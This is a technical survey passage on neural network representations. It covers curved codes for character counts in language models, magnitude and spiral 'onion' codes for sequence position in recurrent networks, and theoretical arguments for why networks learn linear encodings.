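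With straight-line codes, the dot product would multiply the count by the width, which doesn't measure the room left in the line. A count of 45 in a line of 50 gives 2,250 with 5 characters left, and a count of 95 in a line of 140 gives 13,300 with 45 left. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a further reason for the curve. It is a good reason if an attention head makes the comparison, but a model could also copy the width to the current position and subtract the count with a weighted sum, which would work with straight-line codes.

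One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself. The model uses about three in a layer, each with a different rotation. The first head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. It changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, while the second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but together the outputs form an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

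Finally, the model has to compare the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. About nine tenths of the way through its layers, it encodes these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, with only slight curvature, unlike the strongly curved code it starts with. Resolution matters less here because the numbers are small. A weighted sum can approximate the remaining space minus the word's length, so a flat boundary can mostly separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues built such a boundary from average vectors in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It ranked a position just before a line break above another position 91 percent of the time.

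### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six directions that encode the count at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Making this change in only the six directions changed whether the model broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the remaining characters, which is encoded in its own two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

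The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to mislead the model by changing the prompt rather than its activations. Some of the counting heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer predicted the break. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and insertions that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt it more.

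*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three attention heads tracked how much of a sentence remained when the model was asked to write sentences with a given number of words. When the model instead had to infer a length from earlier strings of characters, these heads aligned a curve for the current position with a curve for the target length, with the same ringing. The heads were also active near the ends of table cells, DNA sequences and tweets quoted in news articles.

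Not every model learns to do this well. T-Tech found that GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 percent of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent, so the training data probably matter more than size. In the open models, the count was clearest at layers 3 to 18, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Ten features or one curve

The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same code. In terms of the features, the model's estimate of the count is a list of ten intensities, two or three of which are above zero at a time. In terms of the curve, the estimate is the point on the curve nearest the activation vector, and the vector's length gives the model's confidence. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone closely reproduce the curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

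Researchers can find features automatically, without knowing what the model counts, but then have to explain many interactions between them. The curve makes the rotation by the boundary heads easy to see, but researchers must already know which quantity to plot. The division into ten features does not seem arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes contain features with very similar ranges.

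Both descriptions predict that scaling the vector changes the intensity but not the count, as with a periodic code. Suppose a count of 50 activates one feature at 0.6 and the next at 0.4. If we subtract the baseline and then double the vector, the activations become 1.2 and 0.8. Their ratio is the same, so the count is still 50.

Shrinking the vector can make the descriptions give different counts. Dictionary features often switch off below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, halving the vector leaves the first feature active at 0.3 but switches off the second, which would be at 0.2. The list of features then indicates a smaller count even though the vector's direction has not changed, an error that would lie in the dictionary rather than the model.

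Moving in a straight line between the vectors for two counts should work badly under either description. In the five-dimensional code, the midpoint between the vectors for two counts 44 characters apart has a length of only 0.61. Its dot product is 0.38 with each of those vectors but 0.33 with the vector for the count halfway between them, so a decoder would return one of the original counts instead of the middle one. In the feature description, both of the original features would be half active and the middle one might be off.

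### A mean and a spread on curves

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved interventions on quantities that a model infers from its input. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

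When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations traced a smooth curve. The activations traced another when the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 and the mean stayed fixed. As with the character count, the values were easy to read. Linear probes that chose among the means were right 87 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked less well on pairs of higher means, as expected if the relevant direction changes along the curve.

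Sarfati and colleagues then took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and tried to move them to 500. The straight method added a multiple of the difference between the average vectors for 700 and 300. This moved the mean of the model's predictions, but when the mean reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. The curved method followed a smooth path through the average vectors for the means in between and kept the spread close to 100.

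Deriving the path from the probes worked less well. Pushing in a straight line along the difference between two probes again distorted the spread. A path that followed the gradual change in the probes' directions preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

These results are clearer than those of Raval and colleagues, whose curved steering of broad behaviours sometimes did worse than steering in a straight line. One likely reason is that Sarfati and colleagues knew the quantity exactly and could place the path through activations for known values. Their comparison covers one kind of numerical task in one small model, so it doesn't show how often steering a language model requires a curved path.

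A curve also isn't the only possible code for a mean. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the probability of a number n is

nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²)

plus a term that is the same for every n. If σ is fixed, this expression is linear in μ. Apart from the effects of normalisation, a model that reproduced the formula perfectly could therefore keep the mean on a straight line in its last layer, and the midpoint between 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with the correct spread. The excess spread suggests that the model departs from the formula, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, where the probabilities are so small that errors cost little in training.

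The formula may also explain why the two curves don't simply add. Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for the mean to the shift for the standard deviation to predict the activations for other combinations of the two, but the predictions missed the true positions. A fixed shift for each mean can't match the formula, which divides the mean by σ². The same change in the mean has to alter the log-probabilities four times as much when the standard deviation is 50 as when it is 100.

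## Sequence memory in recurrent networks: position stored as magnitude

A network that repeats a sequence has to remember many tokens at once and the position of each. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that small recurrent networks do this with a magnitude code. Each token has its own direction, and the token's position in the sequence determines the magnitude of its vector. The network adds these vectors together in the same few dimensions. The paper calls the result an "onion representation" because a decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

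### The network and the task

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector of fixed size, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by the rule

new h = (1 − z) · old h + z · u

The vector u is a proposed new state, which the network computes from the current token and the old state. The vector z is the update gate, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. The multiplications are entry by entry, so an entry whose gate is near 1 takes the new value, and one whose gate is near 0 keeps the old value. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into u. Both gates depend on the token and the state, so a network can learn to open or close them during a sequence.

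In the repeat task, the network reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and has to output the same tokens in the same order. It receives each token it outputs as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries on a million sequences, with five networks for each size. The smallest networks got 95 percent of new sequences exactly right, those of size 64 got 97 percent, and the larger ones made almost no errors.

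### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that the network stores each position in its own linear subspace. To test this, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then patched the state by copying the dimensions for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. For example, copying the third position of "k d m c" into "b d a c" should make the network output "b d m c". A patch counted as successful only if the whole output matched.

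The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, so that "b d a c" becomes "bd", "da" and "ac". Pairs are useful to a network that receives its own output, since after outputting "d" it can find the pair that starts with "d" and output "a". Pairs aren't enough when tokens repeat. In "d a d c", two pairs start with "d", so the network would need another mechanism.

Neither hypothesis explained the networks of sizes 48 and 64, so Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates. In a network of size 1,024, the gates of different entries close sharply at different positions, and each entry then keeps its value. In a network of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token changes the state less than the one before.

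This suggested the third hypothesis, that position is a matter of scale. To test it, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position j:

s(j) = g · γʲ + β · j + b

Here g, γ, β and b each have one number per entry of the state. To change the token at position j from A to B, the intervention added s(j) · (E_B − E_A) to the hidden state, and the network then decoded the result. The table gives the success rate of each kind of intervention, and the last row gives the accuracy of a linear probe that reads the whole sequence from the hidden state.

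| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Patching a subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adding a scaled difference of tokens | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At size 64, the magnitude intervention succeeded 87 percent of the time, and the other interventions almost never did. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which forces the scale to change by the same amount from each position to the next. Accuracy fell to 21 percent, so the intervention's success depends on the learned scaling.

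The change from one code to the other is gradual. Csordás and colleagues count networks of size 128 among those with linear subspaces, but even patching pairs worked only about half the time at that size. At size 256, a linear probe read 89 percent of sequences, while patching single positions succeeded only 18 percent of the time. A network can fail the patching test and still have a linear readout, because only patching requires the subspaces to be perpendicular.

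A successful nonlinear intervention can be weak evidence of how a network encodes information if the method is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that patching with unrestricted nonlinear maps can succeed over 80 percent of the time even in networks with random weights. The magnitude intervention is much more restricted. For a network of size 64, it has 2,176 learned parameters, in 30 token vectors and the four vectors that set the scale. Learning a separate vector for every token in every position would require 17,280 parameters.

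### Peeling off one token at a time

The simplest version of the code uses scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so that the tokens a, b and c give

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

Suppose there are only two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The sequence ABA gives (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1). The first entry is larger, so the decoder outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second entry is now larger, so the decoder outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). That leaves (0.01, 0), so the decoder outputs A.

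Multiplying the state by 0.1 gives 0.1a + 0.01b + 0.001c, which moves every token one place later and leaves the first place empty. A decoder that always picks the larger entry misreads this state because it can't output a blank. From (0.101, 0.01) it outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), ten times too much, which leaves (−0.899, 0.01). It then outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1), which leaves (−0.899, −0.09). The second entry is still larger, so it outputs B again, producing ABB.

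This encoding is closer to a packed code than to one that uses the length of the whole vector. For the sequence ABA, the first entry of the state is 1.01, which has a 1 in each digit position where the sequence has an A.

In a GRU, the gates set the scale at which each token is stored. Suppose the state starts at zero and the gates are 0.9 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. After the third token, the first has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.80, the second 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the third 0.01. If the gates stayed at 0.5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and a decoder that started with the largest would return the sequence backwards.

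Removing a layer requires the identity of the token just decoded, which the network gets from its own output. Csordás and colleagues trained new GRUs to decode the hidden states of the size-64 networks. The new decoders scored 98 percent when they received their previous output as input and 25 percent when they did not.

Another probe, which peels off layers explicitly, scored 97 percent on the same states. It normalises the state before classifying it, which would destroy a pure magnitude code. The probe still works because normalisation doesn't change which token is largest relative to the others, and because it subtracts each layer from the original state, which still has the right scale.

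The largest term always dominates only if each token's scale is greater than the sum of all later scales. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, which is below 1 when γ is below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with γ fixed at 0.4 and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five copies reached perfect accuracy.

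Shrinking scales eventually run into the limits of numerical precision. With γ = 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0007 to an entry of 1 has no effect. Yet the GRUs easily learned the code in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries may store the same information and together make up for the rounding in each. They don't know how long a sequence such a code could hold.

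### Which kind of linearity fails

In this code, we can treat "A in second place" as a feature with the fixed vector 0.1A, and likewise for every other token and position. The hidden state is still the sum of the vectors for the features present, so additive composition holds. Changing A to B in second place always adds 0.1(B − A), so constant offsets hold too, and the magnitude intervention relies on them.

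What fails is linear readout. In the toy code with two tokens, consider how the first entry of the state depends on the sequence:

| Sequences | First entry | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| BBB, BBA | 0.00, 0.01 | B |
| BAB, BAA | 0.10, 0.11 | A |
| ABB, ABA | 1.00, 1.01 | B |
| AAB, AAA | 1.10, 1.11 | A |

As the entry increases, the second token changes from B to A, back to B and then back to A, so no single threshold can identify it. The other entry doesn't help, because the two always add up to 1.11. A threshold of 0.5 identifies the first token, because that token has the largest magnitude. In the trained networks of size 64, linear probes scored 1 percent, and ordinary nonlinear probes that predicted the whole sequence at once scored only 4 percent. Guessing would get about 3 percent of single tokens right, so these scores presumably count whole sequences, and the probes may have identified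 the first token much more often.

The code also fails Olah's criterion of intensity as scaling, because scaling a token's vector to a tenth of its length makes it represent the same token in a later position. Each position's contributions stay within a subspace, but all positions share the same one.

Lee and colleagues count the result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. It is a counterexample under their definition, which requires a linear readout, but not under a definition that requires only additive composition.

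Tensor product representations are an older way of describing how networks store structure. They store a token in a position by multiplying every entry of the token's vector by every entry of the position's vector, then adding up the results across the sequence. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) reports that codes of this type approximate the states of recurrent networks very well. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that a linear readout for each position is guaranteed if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The position vectors in the toy code are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

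Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks with hidden states of size 256 to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. When they replaced the real state with a fitted tensor product, the decoder still gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time on average. Offsets between states were also very regular, and adding the difference between two states to a third gave the right state 99.2 percent of the time. Linear probes were almost perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate for some positions in gated ones, so regular offsets don't guarantee an equally good linear readout in trained networks either.

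The trained GRUs don't follow the toy code exactly. In the magnitude intervention, each entry of the state has its own rate of decay. For example, if one entry halves with each position and another shrinks to a quarter, (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.25), which points 18 degrees away from the original. The intervention's success therefore shows that position rescales the entries of a token's vector, but it doesn't show that the vector keeps exactly the same direction.

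### Why width matters

Csordás and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to capacity. To give each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions, a network needs 270 directions (they put it at 300), which is a lot for 64 dimensions. A magnitude code needs only 30 directions, each used at several scales. A network with 1,024 dimensions has plenty of room for separate subspaces.

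This plausibly explains which code a small network tends to learn, but the paper's control experiments show that 64 dimensions are enough for a linear code. These experiments used a separate set of GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence. At size 64, these networks made almost no errors. Patching pairs worked 95 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the magnitude intervention, and a linear probe decoded 89 percent of the sequences. At size 128, patching single positions worked every time. The networks failed to learn the task well only at size 48, where no intervention worked well either.

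A network without feedback can't use its output to peel off layers, which is a good reason for the tokens to be stored separately. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a linear mechanism that would suit such a network. Each position has its own subspace, and at every step the network moves the contents of each subspace to the next one. A single fixed readout from the last subspace then returns the tokens in order.

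Which code a network learns therefore depends on both width and feedback. At size 48, there may not be enough room for a linear code, but at size 64 a linear code is available and the networks with feedback still don't learn it. Perhaps a magnitude code is easier to learn when feedback makes it decodable.

The magnitude intervention also worked 91 to 95 percent of the time in networks of size 256 and above, even though those networks have linear codes. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates in large networks also start open and then close in order as the sequence goes on. An exponential decay can't exactly match how sharply they close, but a mixture of fast and slow decays in different entries can come close enough. The intervention's success alone therefore doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for a magnitude code at sizes 48 and 64 is that the intervention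 succeeded while both kinds of patching and the linear probes failed.

### Spirals in later studies

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the idea on real words. They studied an LSTM, another kind of gated network, with 128 hidden units that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes, or speech sounds. They measured the change each phoneme made to the network's state. As in an onion representation, the change became smaller later in the word. But its direction also varied with position. For the same phoneme, the directions were similar at neighbouring positions and almost perpendicular at distant ones.

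They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and also turns by a fixed angle from one position to the next. To test it, they edited the network's state to replace one phoneme and checked whether the decoder produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | Result is a nonsense word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.10 |
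| Magnitude, as in Csordás and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The spiral did better mainly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are so small that they barely differ. Adding the rotation to a purely shrinking scale raised accuracy on nonsense words from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. This makes it less likely that the spiral did better just because it was more flexible. The edits' success rate rose to 87 percent when Momeni and colleagues left out nonsense words containing three-phoneme combinations that never occurred in the training words. The network's code for position evidently depends on the language it learned, which tests on random sequences could not have shown.

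A spiral lies between the other two codes. If the vectors don't turn, only their magnitude encodes position. If they turn far enough to become perpendicular, each position has its own directions. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows with network size. Such growth would explain the gradual change in the GRUs, but their study covered only one trained network.

The researchers also looked for the code in recordings from electrodes on the auditory cortex of people being monitored for epilepsy. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next as a word went on, with a correlation of −0.38 between the size of the change and the phoneme's position. The decline remained when they compared only phonemes that were about equally predictable. They didn't have enough data to look for a rotation, and the recordings can't show whether the brain uses the size of the response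 to keep track of position.

Spirals also arise in small recurrent networks trained to output each number they receive after a fixed delay (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*). In a linear network, each step multiplies the state by the same matrix W, so an input x that arrived s steps ago contributes Wˢ·w·x to the state, where w is the direction in which inputs enter. In two dimensions, the best W shrinks and rotates the state, so inputs spiral towards zero as they age.

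The sizes run in the opposite order to those in the repeat task, where the first token is the largest. In the delay task, the network must discard inputs it has already reported. Sharma and colleagues also assume linear features from the start, with a separate direction for each age of an input. Their spiral is a form of superposition, in which a fixed readout picks out the input of the right age and the others interfere with it.

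A ReLU on the output can prevent much of this interference. A stored input that is not yet due to be output does no harm while its projection onto the readout is negative, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When inputs were rare, the networks rotated each one by about 270 degrees before outputting it, instead of about 90, so its projection was negative for most of the delay.

### Transformers and state-space models

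Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers and state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, could also learn onion representations, but they didn't test this. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a related effect in transformers that receive no explicit information about position. Before training, the variance of their attention output decreases along the text because later positions average over more tokens, and an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few. The lower layers of a trained model still showed this decrease.

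*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that probes predicted position less accurately from this variance than from the full vectors, so trained models probably have other ways of encoding position. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis, and only for transformers with standard layer normalisation, that a vector's length carries information about how deeply a word is nested in a sentence. In all these cases, a vector's size carries one extra piece of information, which is much simpler than storing several tokens at different scales in one vector.

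An onion representation would also be unsuitable for many tasks. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, it works for recalling a sequence forwards or backwards, but a decoder must remove four tokens before it can reach the fifth. Looking up a value by its key requires access in any order. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines how Mamba, a state-space model, does this. The trained model compresses key-value pairs into its state, and projecting the state back onto the vocabulary approximately recovers the whole table of pairs at once.

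Csordás and colleagues caution that the onion representation shouldn't be dismissed just because only small networks learned it. Large language models may be under similar pressure to compress, since they have far more features than dimensions. But a transformer can attend to the activation vector of any earlier token, so it has less need than a recurrent network to store a whole sequence in one vector. The magnitude code appeared only in networks that had to store a whole sequence in a vector with very few dimensions.

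## Arguments for why networks should learn linear encodings

A weighted sum recovers many features from the activations of large models, although networks can also learn nonlinear codes. Small recurrent networks learn magnitude codes, and language models learn circles and bent curves. Researchers have explained why so many features are linear by pointing to how layers process their inputs, how a language model turns activations into probabilities, how gradient descent behaves, and how many features fit into a vector. These arguments support different kinds of linearity, and some apply only to a model's last layer.

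### What it costs to read a feature

Every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so any neuron in the next layer can directly use a feature that has a linear readout. In the toy network, ReLU(first number − second number − 3) is active only for years after 1940, and it gives 1 for the vector (9, 5). With different weights, other neurons can use the same year with other thresholds or add the intensity of war to it.

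A neuron can use the coarse number x or the fine number y from a packed code only after an earlier layer has unpacked it. Elhage and colleagues argue that such compression would be worthwhile only for storing information across many layers, because most of a network's computation is linear and the network would have to decompress the values before using them.

They also expect such codes to be hard to learn. The encoder and decoder must agree on where the bins begin and end, and both must approximate sudden jumps. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Inside a bin, a tiny change in x doesn't change the bin number, so gradient descent gets little information about where the edges should go.

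A simple layer produces a linear code by default. A neuron becomes more active the better the input matches the pattern in its weights. The layer then multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the pattern is encoded as a direction times a coefficient.

This is a good argument against packed codes but a weaker one against circles. On the circle of days, one direction and a threshold can pick out Monday or any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend. Separating Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days takes more computation. How hard a code is to read therefore depends on which distinctions later layers use. The Othello network fits this well, since "mine" and "yours" are easy to read from its activations, while "black" and "white" are left as an exclusive-or.

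The argument also explains only why a feature should be linearly readable, not why its encoding should be linear. A neuron can recover x with a weighted sum as easily from the curve (x, x²) as from a straight line. It can recover x² from the curve in the same way, so ease of readout may even favour a curved encoding.

### Generalising to new combinations

Elhage and colleagues' third reason is statistical efficiency. If a feature has the same direction in every context, weights that a later layer learns in one context also work in others.

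Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much this matters for red and blue squares and circles. The average activation vector for red squares minus the one for red circles gives one difference vector, and the blue shapes give another. The cosine similarity between the two, α, is 1 when the offset is constant. Consider a classifier that learned to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, with its threshold re-centred for the blue ones. If the blue squares and blue circles are four standard deviations apart, it misclassifies about 2 percent of blue shapes when α is 1, 16 percent when α is 0.5, and half of them when α is 0.

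Constant offsets are useful, but training rewards a network only for doing better on its training examples. A network trained on many red and blue shapes can instead learn separate weights for each color. The argument is stronger for language, where features can combine in so many ways that many combinations are new to the model when they come up.

### Log-odds at the output layer

The output layer gives a more mathematical argument. A language model ends by taking the dot product of its last activation vector h with an output vector u for each token. It then converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

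p(token i) = exp(h·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·uⱼ)

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of token 1 against token 2:

log [p(token 1) / p(token 2)] = h·u₁ − h·u₂ = h·(u₁ − u₂)

The log-odds of any two tokens are therefore an exactly linear function of h. If the difference between the output vectors for "king" and "queen" is (2, 0) and h is (1, 3), the log-odds are 2, so "king" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "queen". Adding (0.5, 0) to h raises the log-odds to 3, which makes "king" about 20 times as likely.

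This holds even for an untrained model with random weights. It gives a direction for each pair of tokens, but a concept such as sex has a direction only if the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and similar pairs are parallel. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) used this as their definition of a linear concept and derived its consequences.

Suppose every such difference is a positive multiple of one vector v. The log-odds for each pair are then a positive multiple of h·v, so v works as a probe for sex. Adding a vector s to h changes the log-odds in proportion to s·v, so s works as a steering vector if s·v is positive. The vector s must also be perpendicular to the language direction v′ to avoid changing the language of the output.

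For example, suppose v = (1, 0) reads sex and v′ = (1, 1) reads language. Adding s = (1, −1) changes sex but not language, since s·v = 1 and s·v′ = 0. Adding v would change both, so reading and writing require different vectors here, as in the toy network.

Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" removes this difference by a change of coordinates that leaves every probability the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In the example, we can turn each output vector (a, b) into (a − b, b) and each activation vector (a, b) into (a, a + b). The sex and language directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The steering vector s also becomes (1, 0), so probing and steering now use the same vector.

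This connects different kinds of linearity, but it assumes from the start that the differences are parallel.

### Why the differences might be parallel

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive parallel differences from a simple model of text. In the model, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male, and a context determines some of these concepts but not others.

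Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose that in every such context, the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same as the odds of "man" against "woman". Then

h·(u_king − u_queen) = h·(u_man − u_woman)

for all these contexts, so the two differences have the same dot product with every one of their activation vectors. They can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of those vectors. Within the space that the contexts span, the differences must be equal.

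The odds match in this way if the concepts are statistically independent. Real text often breaks this condition. For example, a sentence about medieval rulers makes "king" much more likely than "queen" without making "man" much more likely than "woman". Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent.

If the differences are parallel in one model, they should also be parallel in others that make the same predictions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that establishes this under certain conditions. Two models with the same probabilities have the same log-odds, so if their output vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's. Such maps keep parallel vectors parallel. At the last layer, this partly addresses Yao and colleagues' worry that a direction might be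 peculiar to one training run, though the angles between directions can still differ between models.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that each token identifies one combination of concepts. They show that, under several conditions, the last activation vector is approximately

h ≈ A · log p(concepts | text) + b

where log p(concepts | text) is a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. What the model encodes linearly is thus the logarithm of how probable each combination is, given the text. One of the conditions is that, for a sufficiently varied set of tokens, knowing the next token barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues consider this intuitive because many tokens can express the same concept, but it seems hard to satisfy with tokens as informative as "king"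 and "queen".

None of these results implies that a quantity like the year lies on a straight line. For that, a one-year shift in the model's estimate would have to change the log-odds between neighbouring years by the same amount for every pair. This happens if the model's uncertainty always follows a bell curve of the same width, but there is no general reason to expect that.

### What gradient descent adds

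Jiang and colleagues' main result relies on contexts that determine the value of a concept, such as gender. A model should give "queen" almost no probability when the context makes clear that the next word refers to a man, and likewise for "king" when it refers to a woman. The output vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" must therefore have a large positive dot product with the first context's vector and a large negative one with the second's. The same must be true of the output vector for "man" minus the one for "woman", with the same two contexts.

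Suppose the context vectors are (1, 1) for a man and (−1, 1) for a woman, and d = (a, b). The part of the training loss that concerns these contexts is then roughly

exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b)

Many combinations of a and b make this small, including (10, 0) and (20, 9). But gradient descent increases a without limit and moves b towards zero from any starting point. The differences for both pairs of words therefore end up pointing along (1, 0), even if they started in unrelated directions. Researchers call this tendency to reach one solution among many an implicit bias of the training method.

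Jiang and colleagues prove this for any two distinct context vectors, as long as the loss can approach zero. They then train the context vectors too, starting with all the vectors perpendicular and of equal length. The difference between the two context vectors then also aligns with the difference between the word vectors, so the same direction eventually works for both reading and steering without a change of coordinates.

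In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. The concepts were not independent, so matching odds could not fully explain this result. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned best with the differences between matching pairs of words, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

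For one concept's direction to be independent of another concept's value, the training data must contain varied enough contexts. If a model learns only about contexts that determine the value of one concept, alone or together with a second, the direction for the second can depend on the value of the first. Training on more varied contexts removes this dependence.

The main weakness of the theory is that its model has no hidden layers. Each context has its own vector, which training can move freely. In a transformer, the layers compute the context vectors, so changing the weights to improve one vector changes many others. The proofs also cover only the part of the loss that comes from near-impossible tokens. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part mostly determines the vectors' directions, because driving a probability towards zero requires ever longer vectors.

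### Competing for a bottleneck

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) examines which features become easy to read. It assumes a fixed set of interactions (ways that parts of the input combine) and a bottleneck with too few dimensions to keep them all. Under these assumptions, training to predict the next token preserves the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are perpendicular to one another, each one's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

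For example, suppose one interaction occurs in 10 percent of texts and improves the prediction by 0.2 when it occurs, while another occurs in 1 percent and improves it by 1. Averaged over all texts, the first improves predictions by 0.02 and the second by 0.01, so a network with room for only one should keep the first, even though the second helps more when it occurs.

When interactions overlap or tend to occur together, the law no longer ranks individual features. The theory instead identifies a subspace after whitening, a rescaling that makes all directions vary equally and independently. Any set of directions that spans this subspace describes it equally well, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a concept with a familiar name will have its own direction.

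The paper reports that the predicted directions were the most linearly readable in synthetic tests, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. In the controlled tests, they were also the best directions for steering. Because the theory starts from a fixed set of interactions, it is better at explaining why features differ in how easily they can be read than why a network would learn a linear encoding instead of a curved one. Researchers can test its prediction that common features should be more linear by measuring how often features occur in training data.

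### How normalisation can create a linear feature

A linear feature can also arise as a side effect of how a network computes something else. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true statements from false ones.

Each training sequence contains two statements, such as "France, Paris" and "Churchill, British". Either both are correct or both have random answers. A model that detects that the first statement is false can avoid relying on memorised facts to predict the second answer. With many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second answer by up to one bit when half the sequences are true, and by 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

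When the trained layer reads "France", it adds a vector for "Paris" and subtracts one for "France". When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse. If these contributions have equal strength, they cancel for a true statement such as "France, Paris". The false statement "France, Rome" leaves four vectors, for France, Paris, Italy and Rome. If they are perpendicular and each has length 1, their sum has length 2.

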